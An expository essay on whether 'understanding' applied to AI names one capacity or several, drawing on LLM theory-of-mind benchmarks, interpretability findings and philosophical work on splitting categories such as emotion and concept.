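# Splitting or eliminating mental categories such as "understanding" when they are applied to AI

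## The question: is "understanding" one thing?

People who use or study AI systems ask whether the systems understand, reason, believe or remember. Each of these words names a mental category, a class of states or capacities that people first identified in one another. Asking "does it understand?" as a yes-or-no question assumes that "understanding" names one property. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt this; Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson call the assumption the "singleton fallacy". The alternative view is that "understanding" covers several capacities that usually occur together in humans, so an AI system could have some and lack others. A few people would drop the word from science altogether.

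The argument has mostly concerned large language models, the systems underneath chatbots such as ChatGPT. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) shows how it starts, using 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody lacks a piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould (no), will she pay for the chips or report the mould (pay), and, given that she paid, was that reasonable (yes)? A person who gets the first question right would seem to have everything needed to answer the other two.

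GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, correctly answered 98.5% of the questions about awareness, 64.4% of those about what the person would do next, and 40.0% of those about whether that action was reasonable. Every question has two options, so random guessing would score about 50%. The 40.0% score is too far below that to be explained by guessing. More often than not, GPT-5 gave the answer that would be correct if Mary had known about the mould. Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent across the three types of question.

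Two people can read the same results and disagree about whether GPT-5 understands Mary's situation. One looks at the first score and says it does, since it nearly always gets right what Mary can and cannot know. The other looks at the third score and says it doesn't, because an understanding of ignorance that disappears as soon as it is needed hardly counts as understanding. More results of the same sort would not settle their disagreement.

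The model may already have the knowledge it needs and require only a reminder to use it. Gu and colleagues tried such a reminder by putting a model's own answer about awareness back into the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the "was it reasonable" questions rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's rose only from 15.3% to 42.2%. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ran similar trials on small open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised the mental state in 99.4% of stories but predicted the behaviour in 28.9%, or in 63.2% with a reminder. They warn that such an improvement does not prove the model had the knowledge all along, and that the remaining errors do not prove it lacks a capacity.

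Newer models have a version of the same problem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) begins with a user who wants to get the car washed 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. On 1,145 requests with an impossible premise, the best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026), spotted the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases. This result doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the team kept the items that made a model fail. For four models, the team then took the cases where the response had mentioned the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the relevant fact directly. The models answered over 90% of these questions correctly. That figure slightly overstates how often models know the relevant fact, because the responses in that sample had already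 shown some sign of knowing it.

### Why one test is enough for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why teachers do not normally need three questions. It defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant string of text, such as a definition of a haiku or a candidate haiku, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f\**. Humans get concepts wrong in a limited number of ways. For example, a person who believes that haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. There is therefore a small set of questions, called a "keystone", such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with *f\** on the keystone agrees with it everywhere. Exams test people's understanding of a concept by asking these keystone questions.

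We can infer understanding from a language model's exam results only if the model could misinterpret concepts in the same ways we do, and its misinterpretations seem to differ from ours. Seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes a similar but milder mismatch between tasks in 2026 models. The strongest model's ratings of words on fourteen dimensions of meaning correlate with human ratings at about 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, but models differ from people much more when they list a concept's properties freely.

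These studies cast doubt on the habit of inferring one ability from another. In people, the ability to define a concept and the ability to use it mostly occur together, and we call both "understanding".

### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes on a result. In the first stage of training, the network processes an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. Further training on sample conversations and human rankings of answers then gets the model to follow instructions rather than just continue text.

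A language model is trained to predict tokens, but that objective doesn't specify what the network learns to do in order to meet it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot understand anything because it only predicts tokens.

To find that out, researchers look inside the model. As a model processes a sentence, each token has a long list of numbers attached to it, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for some property or thing, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers can train a simple classifier to detect that property from the numbers. They can also erase it, and the verbs then stop agreeing with their subjects, which shows that the model was using the information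 as well as carrying it. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a procedure.

Research on addition shows that a language model can use more than one procedure for a single task. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) summarizes their finding on arithmetic by saying that models add along two parallel pathways, one exact for single digits and one that estimates the rough size of the result. For 47 + 38, the exact pathway would supply the final 5 and the other would supply something in the eighties. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of features in Llama 3.1 8B, including one for the last digit of the sum. Both are small models from 2024, and a frontier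 model of late 2026 may not add this way.

The number of procedures an investigator finds also depends on the method. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* applied automatic labelling to about 200 addition problems. The resulting groups had names like "digit tokens", and almost none corresponded to a step of arithmetic.

### The dispute since 2022

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveyed the debate when GPT-3 was the best-known model and ChatGPT was new. One camp held that these systems truly understood language, if not yet at a human level. The other held that they had learned the form of language without its meaning because they had no experience of the world. A model can use the word "tickle", for example, but has never felt a tickle. Some thought "understanding" was the wrong category and compared the models to libraries. In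 a 2022 poll of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% did not. Respondents had to decide for themselves which sense was meant, so two people could have answered differently while expecting exactly the same behaviour from the models.

A good example for the sceptics was BERT, an early language model that came close to human scores on a test of judging arguments. Researchers then found that words like "not" in the answer options indicated which option was correct. Without those cues, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of random guessing.

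Mitchell and Krakauer did not side with either camp. They proposed that human understanding relies on compressed causal models built from little data, while language models exploit statistical correlations on a scale no person could manage. What the models do may count as a different mode of understanding, part of a "larger zoo of related concepts", better suited to some problems and worse for others. They suggested this more than argued for it, and they gave no test for whether two modes are really distinct. Some of what they listed as missing in the models of 2022 would also need checking again today.

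After four years of rapid improvement, Millière and Buckner describe models that match or exceed people on graduate-level science and advanced mathematics benchmarks, but a debate that is still "starkly polarized". Philosophers disagree about whether a model's words mean anything. Some still hold that training on text never connects words to things. Others reply that words can borrow their reference from the people who wrote the training data, much as a person can talk about Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him. A third group locates meaning in a word's relations to other words, which are plentiful in text. Each theory makes different evidence relevant. Millière and Buckner add that authors use "reasoning" and "understanding" in different senses and so risk talking past one another.

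That diagnosis of how speakers use the word is surely right but incomplete, because a word can also cause trouble when everybody uses it in the same sense.

### Jade

Words, concepts, categories and kinds are easy to confuse. A *word* is part of a language. A *concept* is what a person thinks with, so an English speaker and a French speaker can have the same concept but different words for it. A *category* is the class of things a word or concept applies to. A *kind* is a class whose members share many properties for a common reason, so we can expect what we learn about some of them to hold for the rest. The things in a kitchen drawer form a category but not a kind, whereas gold is a kind because its atoms share a structure that explains how it melts, conducts and resists rust.

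"Bank" is one word for two concepts, which a dictionary can distinguish. "Jade" was one word for one concept and one category, but the category contained two kinds of stone. Buyers and carvers used the word for a hard, tough, often green stone that takes a fine polish. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that some of these stones were jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and others were nephrite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium that usually contains some iron and has a different crystal structure.

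This matters for inference, as the philosopher Jaegwon Kim stressed in the early 1990s. Suppose that every piece of jade a geologist has measured happens to be jadeite, with a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre. She concludes that all jade has that density. Then she measures a piece of nephrite, which is also called jade but has a density of about 3.0. Her earlier measurements were correct, but she treated evidence about one mineral as evidence about the other because they shared a name. Her mistake doesn't show that jade is unreal.

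A cognitive ontology is the set of mental states, processes and capacities that exist according to a theory of the mind. The question is whether "understanding" should be one entry in that set or several. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and studying one reveals little about the other. If "understanding" is similar, we may learn little about how well a model writes haikus from how well it defines them. The analogy is limited because chemists could agree to classify minerals by composition and crystal structure, while there is no such agreement about mental capacities. Grouping them by shared mechanism, shared function or shared developmental history could produce different categories.

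### Four answers, and a test between two of them

One can answer the question of whether GPT-5 understands Mary's situation with a plain yes or no, but must then explain the scores that point the other way as an artifact of the test or an error in performance. One can also answer "to some degree", as most benchmarks implicitly do; GPT-5's average over the three questions is 67.7%. A third answer is that GPT-5 has one of the relevant capacities, recognising what Mary is unaware of, but lacks another, drawing the consequences, or has it only patchily. Finally, one can decline the question and ask better ones. Saxena and colleagues partly do this when they recommend that researchers report recognition and application separately. Scientific eliminativists, who hold that a science should drop a category that covers several kinds, would make the replacement permanent.

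Understanding something to some degree is different from having some of several kinds of understanding, though people often treat the two as the same modest answer. Suppose two students take a French exam with 50 reading questions and 50 conversation questions. Ana gets 25 of each right, while Ben gets all the reading questions right and all the conversation questions wrong. Both score 50%. That score describes Ana fairly, since she has a middling command of French and will probably get half of any further questions right. Ben can read a novel but cannot order lunch in French, so his score does not predict how he will do on either kind of question.

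There is a precise way to state what the single scale commits one to. Wu and colleagues fit their results with a standard model from educational testing, which gives each language model one ability, θ, and each question one difficulty, β:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

If one system has a higher θ than another, it has a better chance on *every* question, hard or easy, so it should score higher on any large batch. Their own figures for the two strongest models from different companies do not show this pattern.

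| Type of impossible request | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool lacks a needed property (carrying water in a slotted spoon) | 30.3% | 52.8% |
| Setting prevents the action (using a lighter 50 m under water) | 45.7% | 39.0% |
| Time or biology forbids it (preventing yesterday's rain) | 62.5% | 42.9% |
| Wrong sort of thing for the rule (paying with a photo of banknotes) | 63.1% | 46.4% |

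GPT-5.5 is well ahead on the first row and behind on the others, so neither model simply has more of what the test measures. The way the team chose items may explain part of this pattern, since a model resembling the one they used for selection would look worse than it is. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports a similar pattern, though with only five trials per model. GPT-5.5 passed the first stage of a physics task in all five trials and failed a later stage in three, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the first stage once and that later stage four times. A result from Saxena and colleagues is perhaps more telling. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Llama's score for predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 66.0% but lowered its score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%.

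Crossed scores are evidence against a single scale, but they do not by themselves establish two kinds of understanding. A plumber and an accountant might each outscore the other on different parts of a general-knowledge quiz simply because they have learned different things. Uneven scores within one system are even weaker evidence. GPT-5's falling scores on the Mary questions could mean only that each question needs one more step than the last, which is compatible with understanding being a matter of degree. Showing that recognising Mary's ignorance and acting on it belong to different kinds would require evidence that the successes within each group have a common source and that the two sources differ. Damour established the equivalent for jade by analysing the stones.

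## Splitting, lumping and eliminating a category

Damour's analysis showed mineralogists that jade was two kinds of stone, but jewellers still sell both as jade. Finding out whether a category covers two kinds does not settle whether to keep using its name.

Splitting a category means replacing it with two or more because its members turn out to belong to different kinds. Lumping means merging categories that scientists had thought distinct. Chemists did this when they explained burning and rusting as reactions with oxygen. Eliminating a category means dropping it from a science altogether.

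A category can have a good definition without being a natural kind. The philosopher Paul Griffiths, in *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, uses the example of vitamins. We can define them as chemicals that people need and cannot make, or can make only in favourable conditions, as with vitamin D. But vitamins have very different functions in the body, and shortages of them cause different diseases, so a doctor won't learn much about rickets by studying scurvy. Griffiths sees no sense in a scientific project on the nature of vitamins in general.

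He calls a category minimally natural if knowing that something belongs to it lets us predict its other properties better than chance. Many categories pass that test, so he expects a good kind to support reliable predictions across a wide range of properties. Which properties matter depends on the subject. "Domestic pet" is a useless category for an anatomist, but it might be a good one in a theory of domestication.

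With that in hand, the argument for splitting a category C into A and B goes like this:

1. What researchers learn about some members of A usually holds for the rest of A, across a wide range of the properties they study. The same is true of B.
2. What they learn about A seldom holds for B, apart from the features that led people to put both in C.
3. A science should sort things into the classes that best support this sort of inference.
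4. So the science should study A and B separately.

An argument for lumping would reverse step 2 by showing that findings about A do hold for B. An argument for eliminating C has to continue:

5. Keeping the word "C" does harm. For example, researchers apply findings about A to B, or argue past one another.
6. The word also does some good, such as helping people who study A and people who study B to find each other's work, but less good than harm.
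7. A science should drop a word that does more harm than good.
8. So the science should drop "C".

A pluralist accepts the argument through step 4 but rejects step 5 or step 6. People can keep using the word "jade" even though it refers to two different minerals.

### Griffiths on emotion

The best-known attempt to split a mental category is Griffiths's *What Emotions Really Are* (1997), which argues that "emotion" covers at least two, and probably three, kinds of state.

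Suppose a man in a nightclub queue is poked hard in the back. He spins round with a threatening face, his body ready to fight, before he sees that a woman has tripped and is smiling apologetically. Griffiths calls this kind of response an *affect program*. It is brief and automatic, begins before the brain has finished processing sensory input, and occurs in every human culture. It also uses old brain structures that we share with many other vertebrates.

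A woman's guilt about her marriage may affect what she concedes to her husband through a long session with their lawyers. Her guilt responds to a complicated situation, lasts far longer than a flash of anger, and is part of how she plans. Griffiths called such states *higher cognitive emotions*. His remaining class is the *socially sustained pretence*. For example, a man who loses his job and goes on a killing spree may be out of control and also be following a script he has picked up from real and fictional cases.

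Griffiths says that his case rests mainly on the affect programs and the higher cognitive emotions, and he describes his account of the pretences as tentative. He came to regret the phrase "higher cognitive emotions" because it suggested that he had a theory of them, and he switched to "complex emotions". He does firmly conclude that complex emotions are unlikely to be mere blends of affect programs. Sexual jealousy and moral indignation, for instance, do not seem to differ only in their proportions of anger and loss.

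That establishes a difference, but step 2 also needs a reason to expect that findings about affect programs will not carry over to complex emotions. Griffiths takes his reason from evolutionary biology. Two traits are *homologous* if they descend from the same ancestral trait, and *analogous* if natural selection shaped them separately for the same function. The wings of bats and birds are analogous, with similar aerodynamics but very different internal structures. Similarities between analogous traits tend to disappear on closer study, while homologous traits are often more alike underneath than on the surface. This is why neuroscientists could base a widely accepted account of human fear on experiments with rats. They could not have based it on experiments with octopuses, even if octopuses also have some state that protects them from danger.

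Griffiths then argues that affect-program fear and complex fear are related in the way analogous traits are. Both respond to danger but may share little else. Psychologists and neuroscientists look for the mechanisms that produce behaviour, so a category that groups states by function is the wrong one for them, though an ecologist might find it useful.

By this standard, any trait a language model shares with people is like the wings of bats and birds, because the two did not inherit it from a common ancestor. The underlying mechanisms could still match, but we can't presume so from similar behaviour, whereas with a chimpanzee we cautiously can.

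Several people have tried to restore emotion as a single category. Louis Charland argues that all emotions share one core process, an ancient way of generating feelings. Griffiths replies that any such process would also operate in hunger, thirst, pain and pleasure, so the kind it defines would be much broader than emotion. He compares it to "chemical substance", a category that covers everything chemists study, so chemists learn little about a thing by placing it there. His reply seems to me to show only that "emotion" is the wrong name for the kind, since Charland would still have found something real that all these states share.

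Martha Nussbaum treats emotions as a single category because, on her view, every emotion is an intelligent response to something the person values. Anger, for example, always involves a judgment that somebody has wronged them. Griffiths objects that people still feel disgust at finding a cockroach in a drink even when they know it has been sterilised. If the disgust were a judgment that the drink is unsafe, that knowledge should remove it. The process behind the disgust has no access to what the person knows, so describing it as a judgment hides how it works.

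The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio took a pluralist position. He preferred to keep the traditional word, say clearly how he was using it, and wait for more evidence before reclassifying anything. More recently, *Low-level Appraisal Processes and the Discontinuity of Basic and Higher Cognitive Emotions* has challenged the split itself, arguing that a newly described form of Pavlovian learning undermines the supposed difference in how the two sorts of emotion assess a situation. If that is right, scientists may have to lump together some of what Griffiths split.

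### Which differences in mechanism count?

Griffiths divides emotions by their mechanisms, and neuroscientists divide memory the same way. Because brain damage can destroy a person's ability to retain new facts while sparing the ability to learn new skills, neuroscientists infer that these are two kinds of memory. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, states the rule behind this inference and shows where it goes wrong. The rule is that if two distinct mechanisms produce what we took to be one kind of thing, there are really two kinds.

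His test case is an argument by the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran. A circle looks up to 30% bigger among small circles than among large ones. But when people reach for a poker chip in the middle of such a display, their fingers open by the right amount. The illusion affects whatever produces the conscious impression but not whatever guides the hand. Carbon monoxide poisoning left one patient, D.F., unable to recognise objects by their shape, yet she could put a letter through a slot without error. Ramachandran concluded that the single self "in charge" of a person's life is an illusion, because no single thing in the brain corresponds to it.

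Craver points out that this argument has the same form as the argument about memory and that its evidence is at least as good. Yet the conclusion is hard to accept, and the same rule would eliminate the category "mouse", since every mouse contains countless distinct mechanisms. Kidneys are a simpler counterexample, because either kidney can fail while the other works, but nobody thinks a person has two kinds of blood-filtering.

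He proposes two restrictions. First, a difference in mechanism justifies a split only if we can also tell the two capacities apart by their circumstances or history, such as what triggers them and what they do for the organism. Memory for facts and memory for skills meet this condition, but the two kidneys do not. Second, he separates entities from activities. An entity such as a frog can contain any number of mechanisms and still be one kind of thing, so someone who wants to keep the self as a category can argue that it is an entity too. This defence seems less promising for "understanding", which is more naturally a capacity than an object.

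A related defence might work better. Scarantino, in *Evidence of Coordination as a Cure for Concept Eliminativism*, observes that an elephant's parts differ enormously but work together in ways that let biologists generalise about elephants. He accepts Griffiths's split because he does not see affect programs, complex emotions and pretences as parts of a larger whole. Anyone who wants to split "understanding" therefore has to show both that its components differ and that they do not form a working whole that supports generalisations of its own.

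Even with these restrictions, somebody has to decide what counts as one mechanism. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), Craver argues that convention inevitably plays a part in choosing which mechanisms define a kind and in deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type. For example, a kidney and a dialysis machine both remove waste from blood across a membrane. A doctor who wants to know how quickly a patient's blood will clear may treat them as the same type, but for a biologist studying how tissue repairs itself, they have almost nothing in common.

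The two pathways that Lindsey and colleagues found for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku raise the same difficulty. They can be described in detail as two mechanisms, one for the last digit and one for the rough size of the sum, or more coarsely as two parts of a single mechanism for adding. Philosophers who ask whether remembering and imagining are one kind of process have a similar problem. *Interpreting Continuism as a Mechanistic Thesis* suggests that they may be having several debates at once, because different ways of sorting kinds give different answers.

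This does not make splitting arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests. On Craver's account, interests help to choose the question, but once someone has asked whether kidneys and dialysis machines repair themselves in the same way, the answer does not depend on what anyone wants. His account does weaken step 3 of the argument for splitting. "The classes that best support inference" has to mean those that best support inference about some chosen set of properties, and two people who choose different sets can both be right.

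Piccinini and Scott (2006), in *Splitting Concepts*, offer a narrower condition for splitting the category "concept", which covers the representations that people think with. Psychologists should split it if they can explain the evidence only by positing different kinds of representation that the mind processes independently. Different tasks might require different kinds, as when a person uses one to recognise a dog and another to reason about dogs. Different subject matter might also require them, so that a person uses one kind to think about dogs and another to think about numbers. Piccinini and Scott leave it to future research to determine whether either is the case.

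GPT-5's uneven scores on the Mary questions are not enough to show independent processing, since a single representation of Mary's ignorance, used unreliably, could produce them. An experimenter could test for separate processes by disrupting the processing behind one answer and checking whether the model still gives the other.

### Dropping the word without denying the thing

Scientific eliminativists accept that the things in a category exist but deny that they form a single kind. When Griffiths writes that there is no such thing as emotion, he means it in the sense in which there is no such thing as jade, which Damour found to be two different minerals. People still get angry and feel guilty, just as jade carvings still exist.

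Paul Churchland's *eliminative materialism* is far more radical. In 1981 Churchland argued that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires amounts to a theory of what causes behaviour, that this theory is badly wrong, and that neuroscience will eventually replace it. We would then conclude that there are no beliefs, just as chemists concluded that there was no phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning materials released. When we say that a woman took an umbrella because she believed it would rain, Churchland would deny that she was in any such state, whereas someone who splits "belief" would accept that she was and ask which kind of belief it was.

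In *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, Ramsey wants to keep splitting a category distinct from Churchland's eliminativism. He finds it ironic that those who split categories often insist that science should not put different things under one label, yet put their own view under the same label as Churchland's.

Splitting a category also differs from noticing that a word is ambiguous, as "bank" is. We could settle the disagreement about GPT-5 by asking each side what it meant if "understanding" were only ambiguous. But if the word covers several kinds, people could agree on what they mean by it and still draw bad inferences.

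### Objections to the whole procedure

Samuli Pöyhönen thinks that the scheme of splitting, lumping and eliminating oversimplifies how scientific concepts work by treating them all as names for natural kinds. He blames this assumption for the deadlock over Edouard Machery's proposal to drop "concept" from psychology, in which both sides appeal to features of natural kinds and reach opposite conclusions. He would first distinguish three types of scientific concept that the phrase "natural kind" conflates.

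The history of "gene" supports him. Classical geneticists identified genes by their effects on organisms, and they used mutations to interfere with development and study the results. They had no general theory of development in which genes were the controlling factor, and biologists now use the word in at least three ways. The concept was still useful because it helped classical geneticists work out where to intervene.

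An eliminativist can accept this, since steps 5 and 6 already cover whether the word does more harm than good, and guiding experiments counts as a good. But Pöyhönen's complaint is an objection to anyone who goes directly from "these are two kinds" to "drop the word". It also gives a reason to doubt step 3, because scientists want more from a concept than support for inferences from one member of a class to another.

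Henry Taylor and Peter Vickers think that eliminativists do not need natural kinds at all. As a field grows, its researchers use one word for more and more purposes, and they find that different definitions suit different purposes. Taylor and Vickers call this *conceptual fragmentation* and expect it to happen to most scientific concepts. In materials science, for instance, "hard" can mean difficult to scratch, dent or break. They would drop a fragmented word only in discussions where it serves many purposes or where the conclusion depends heavily on its meaning.

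Taylor and Vickers argue that defining a term is not always enough to prevent disputes over it. Their example is Mathias Frisch, who argued that classical electrodynamics is an inconsistent theory. Frisch stated what he meant by "theory", but other philosophers still objected because they meant something slightly different by it. Taylor and Vickers would drop the word "understand" in settings like the 2022 poll that asked whether a text-trained model could understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

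Taylor and Vickers's approach makes elimination much easier to justify. Conference organizers could ban "understanding" for a day because speakers kept talking past one another, even if the organizers knew nothing about how a model works. But the speakers would need other words, and if those also covered several kinds, the bad inferences would continue. Choosing good replacements requires the evidence about kinds that Taylor and Vickers hoped to do without.

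They also assume that dropping a word unnecessarily does little harm. Conix and Chi (2020) give reasons to doubt this in *Against Natural Kind Eliminativism*, using the example of "natural kind", a concept that Ian Hacking and David Ludwig had argued for abandoning. Hacking noted that the standard examples of natural kinds include tigers, gold, heat and multiple sclerosis, which seem to have nothing interesting in common. He predicted that philosophers would improve their work by deleting every mention of natural kinds.

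Conix and Chi concede that no single theory fits all these cases. They defend the concept of a natural kind because it helps people investigate. It lets philosophers ask how the different sorts of kind are related, which they could not easily do with only the narrower concepts. The term also holds a research community together. Conix and Chi mapped 96 articles on natural kinds from eleven philosophy journals by the references they shared and found a closely connected network, whereas 62 articles on objectivity fell into scattered clusters. They also looked at researchers outside philosophy who had cited the natural-kind articles. On average, 88.8% of these researchers' references to the eleven journals were to articles on natural kinds.

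That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Conix and Chi selected the researchers for having cited an article on natural kinds. Anyone who had cited those journals only once would automatically score 100%. A map of citations also can't show whether the community would have formed around some other phrase.

Conix and Chi require the research to be making progress, in addition to having the network, because a confused concept can also attract loyal followers. They add that it makes sense to abandon a concept only when something better is available. Someone who wants to keep "emotion" or "understanding" on these grounds would have to point to discoveries that the general word helped people make.

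## Machery's argument for eliminating "concept"

In a 2009 book, Machery argued for dropping the word "concept", even though psychologists have discovered a great deal about concepts since the 1970s. He summarised his case in 2010 in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*. Alongside the summary, the journal printed 27 replies, few of which supported dropping the word.

Machery starts by defining "concept" as psychologists use the word. In this sense, a concept of dogs is the knowledge about dogs that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses *by default* in nearly all higher cognition, such as classifying an animal as a dog, guessing what other dogs are like, and understanding a sentence about one. "Knowledge" here includes false beliefs. Whatever else the person knows about dogs is background knowledge, which comes to mind only when a task requires it. Philosophers, by contrast, usually mean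 whatever enables a person to have beliefs and desires about dogs at all.

Default knowledge comes to mind in every context. When asked whether a cheetah can outrun a man, most people say yes without considering newborn or arthritic cheetahs. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou found evidence of such knowledge in 1982 by timing people as they confirmed that things had certain properties. They confirmed that skunks stink about as quickly after reading about a skunk under a willow as after reading about one that had stunk up the neighbourhood. But they took longer to confirm that people can walk on a roof when the sentence was about renovating it than when it creaked under a repairman. People seem to think of the smell whenever they read "skunk", but they don't always think of walking on a roof when they read "roof".

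Barsalou later argued that people construct their concepts afresh for each task. He pointed out that their judgments change with the context, including their judgments about which birds are typical. Machery replies that a person can retrieve the same default knowledge each time and then adapt it. He adds that when people rate typicality twice, their ratings correlate at about 0.8, which would be surprising if they constructed the concept afresh each time.

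### Prototypes, exemplars and theories

For decades, psychologists argued about what kind of knowledge makes up a concept. Some thought a concept of dogs was a *prototype*, a statistical summary of dogs' typical features, such as fur, four legs and barking. Others thought it was a set of *exemplars*, memories of particular dogs such as Fido and Rover. Still others thought it was a *theory*, made up of causal and general knowledge, such as that dogs give birth to dogs. Someone who sees an unfamiliar animal might therefore call it a dog because it has the usual features, because it looks like Fido, or because its mother was a dog.

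Machery thinks that people have all three. His heterogeneity hypothesis makes five claims:

1. A person typically has several concepts of the same thing, such as several concepts of dogs.
2. Those concepts have very little in common that would interest a psychologist.
3. Prototypes, exemplars and theories are among the kinds of concept that people have.
4. People typically use prototypes, exemplars and theories in distinct cognitive processes.
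5. Psychologists should drop the word "concept".

The evidence for prototypes includes experiments with patterns of nine dots. Participants study heavily distorted versions of one pattern and then judge whether new patterns belong with them. Although they have never seen the undistorted original, they accept it most often, followed by slight distortions, heavy distortions and random patterns. This suggests that they have averaged the patterns they studied, but exemplar theories predict the same order, because the original resembles the studied patterns more closely overall than a new distortion does. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda argued that only a prototype could explain how steeply acceptance fell from one type of pattern to the next. Safa Zaki and Joe Cruz reply that the steepness came at least partly from a flaw in the choice of patterns.

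Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer found a way to separate the two theories in 1978. They taught people to sort figures into two categories, A and B. Each figure had four features with two possible values, so we can write it as four digits:

| Category | Figures |
|---|---|
| A | 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111 |
| B | 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000 |

Each feature is usually 1 in category A, so the prototype is 1111. The figure 1110 matches it on three features and 1010 on two. If people compare each figure with a prototype, they should find 1110 easier. But they made fewer mistakes with 1010.

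Exemplar theory explains why. The figure 1010 differs by a single feature from two other members of A and from no members of B, whereas 1110 differs by a single feature from one other member of A and two members of B. Medin and Schaffer's model multiplies similarity by some fraction *s* for every feature that differs, and then compares the totals:

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{\text{total similarity to members of A}}{\text{total similarity to members of A and B}}$$

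If *s* is 0.2, for example, the chance of answering "A" comes to 92% for 1010 and 76% for 1110.

Justin Couchman and colleagues point out that categories like these discourage people from forming prototypes, because the members share few features and participants see the same few figures so often that they memorise them. The result therefore shows that people can classify by exemplars, but not how often they do so with dogs.

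The best-known evidence for theories is an experiment by Lance Rips. He asked people about a round object midway in size between a US quarter and a pizza. They judged it more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they knew that the mint fixes the size of quarters, while a cook can make a pizza any size. So people don't categorize by similarity alone.

However, Edward Smith and Steven Sloman failed to reproduce Rips's result when they told people to answer quickly. Thomas Blanchard suspects that the knowledge about coins and pizzas is background knowledge, in which case it is not part of a concept as Machery defines one. Machery answers that rapid retrieval is evidence that knowledge is default, but isn't required for it to be default. He gets more support from another experiment, in which people learned how the features of some invented animals caused one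 another and used that causal knowledge even under time pressure. But the experimenters thought their participants might still be judging by similarity, with extra weight on the features that were causes.

### The pragmatic premise

If Machery's first four claims are true, prototypes, exemplars and theories share too few scientifically important properties for concepts to be a natural kind. He agrees that this is not enough to justify eliminating the word "concept". His argument also needs the pragmatic premise that scientists should drop a term that doesn't pick out a natural kind, unless keeping it would clearly do more good than harm.

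Machery's premise is more demanding than the rule that a science should drop a word if it does more harm than good. Under his premise, psychologists should drop "concept" even if its harms and benefits are roughly equal.

Machery thinks the main harm of keeping the word "concept" is that psychologists go on looking for one theory of all concepts. When an experiment favours exemplars, they count it against prototypes, though people could have both. They also neglect questions about how prototypes, exemplars and theories work together, such as what happens when a person's prototype and theory disagree. Nina Strohminger and Bradley Moore object that he provides little evidence of any harm, and that the rivalry between the camps seems to have produced many good experiments. Machery concedes that his claim is partly speculative. Some psychologists had also studied the questions he calls neglected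 without giving up the word. In 1991, for example, Scott Allen and Lee Brooks showed that a rule and a set of remembered examples could lead the same person to conflicting classifications.

Other critics say that his argument would eliminate far too much, since representations and nutrients are probably not natural kinds either. Machery replies that psychologists are not looking for a general theory of representations, so they have no misguided search to give up. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes his conclusion depend on what psychologists are trying to find. If they stopped looking for a single theory of concepts, they would have much less reason to stop using the word "concept".

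### Three concepts or three parts of one?

Machery's closest rivals are hybrid theorists. They agree that people have prototypes, exemplars and theories of dogs but regard them as parts of a single concept. To settle the matter, we need some way to tell whether two pieces of knowledge belong to the same concept. Machery proposes that they do only if they meet two conditions:

- *Connection*: retrieving one of them makes it easier to retrieve and use the other.
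- *Coordination*: they do not produce conflicting judgments that the person considers equally authoritative.

Suppose a man believes that grandmothers have grey hair and that a grandmother is the mother of a parent. He then meets a dark-haired woman of 45 who has a grandson. His two beliefs support opposite conclusions about whether she is a grandmother, but he readily accepts that she is one and treats grey hair as a rough guide that was wrong in this case. The two beliefs are coordinated, so they can be parts of one concept.

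Machery and Selja Seppälä looked for cases in which people accept two conflicting judgments. They asked people about pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Depending on the pair, between 20% and 80% of people accepted both sentences. Machery suggests that those who accepted both sentences about tomatoes used a theory of tomatoes to judge one and a prototype to judge the other.

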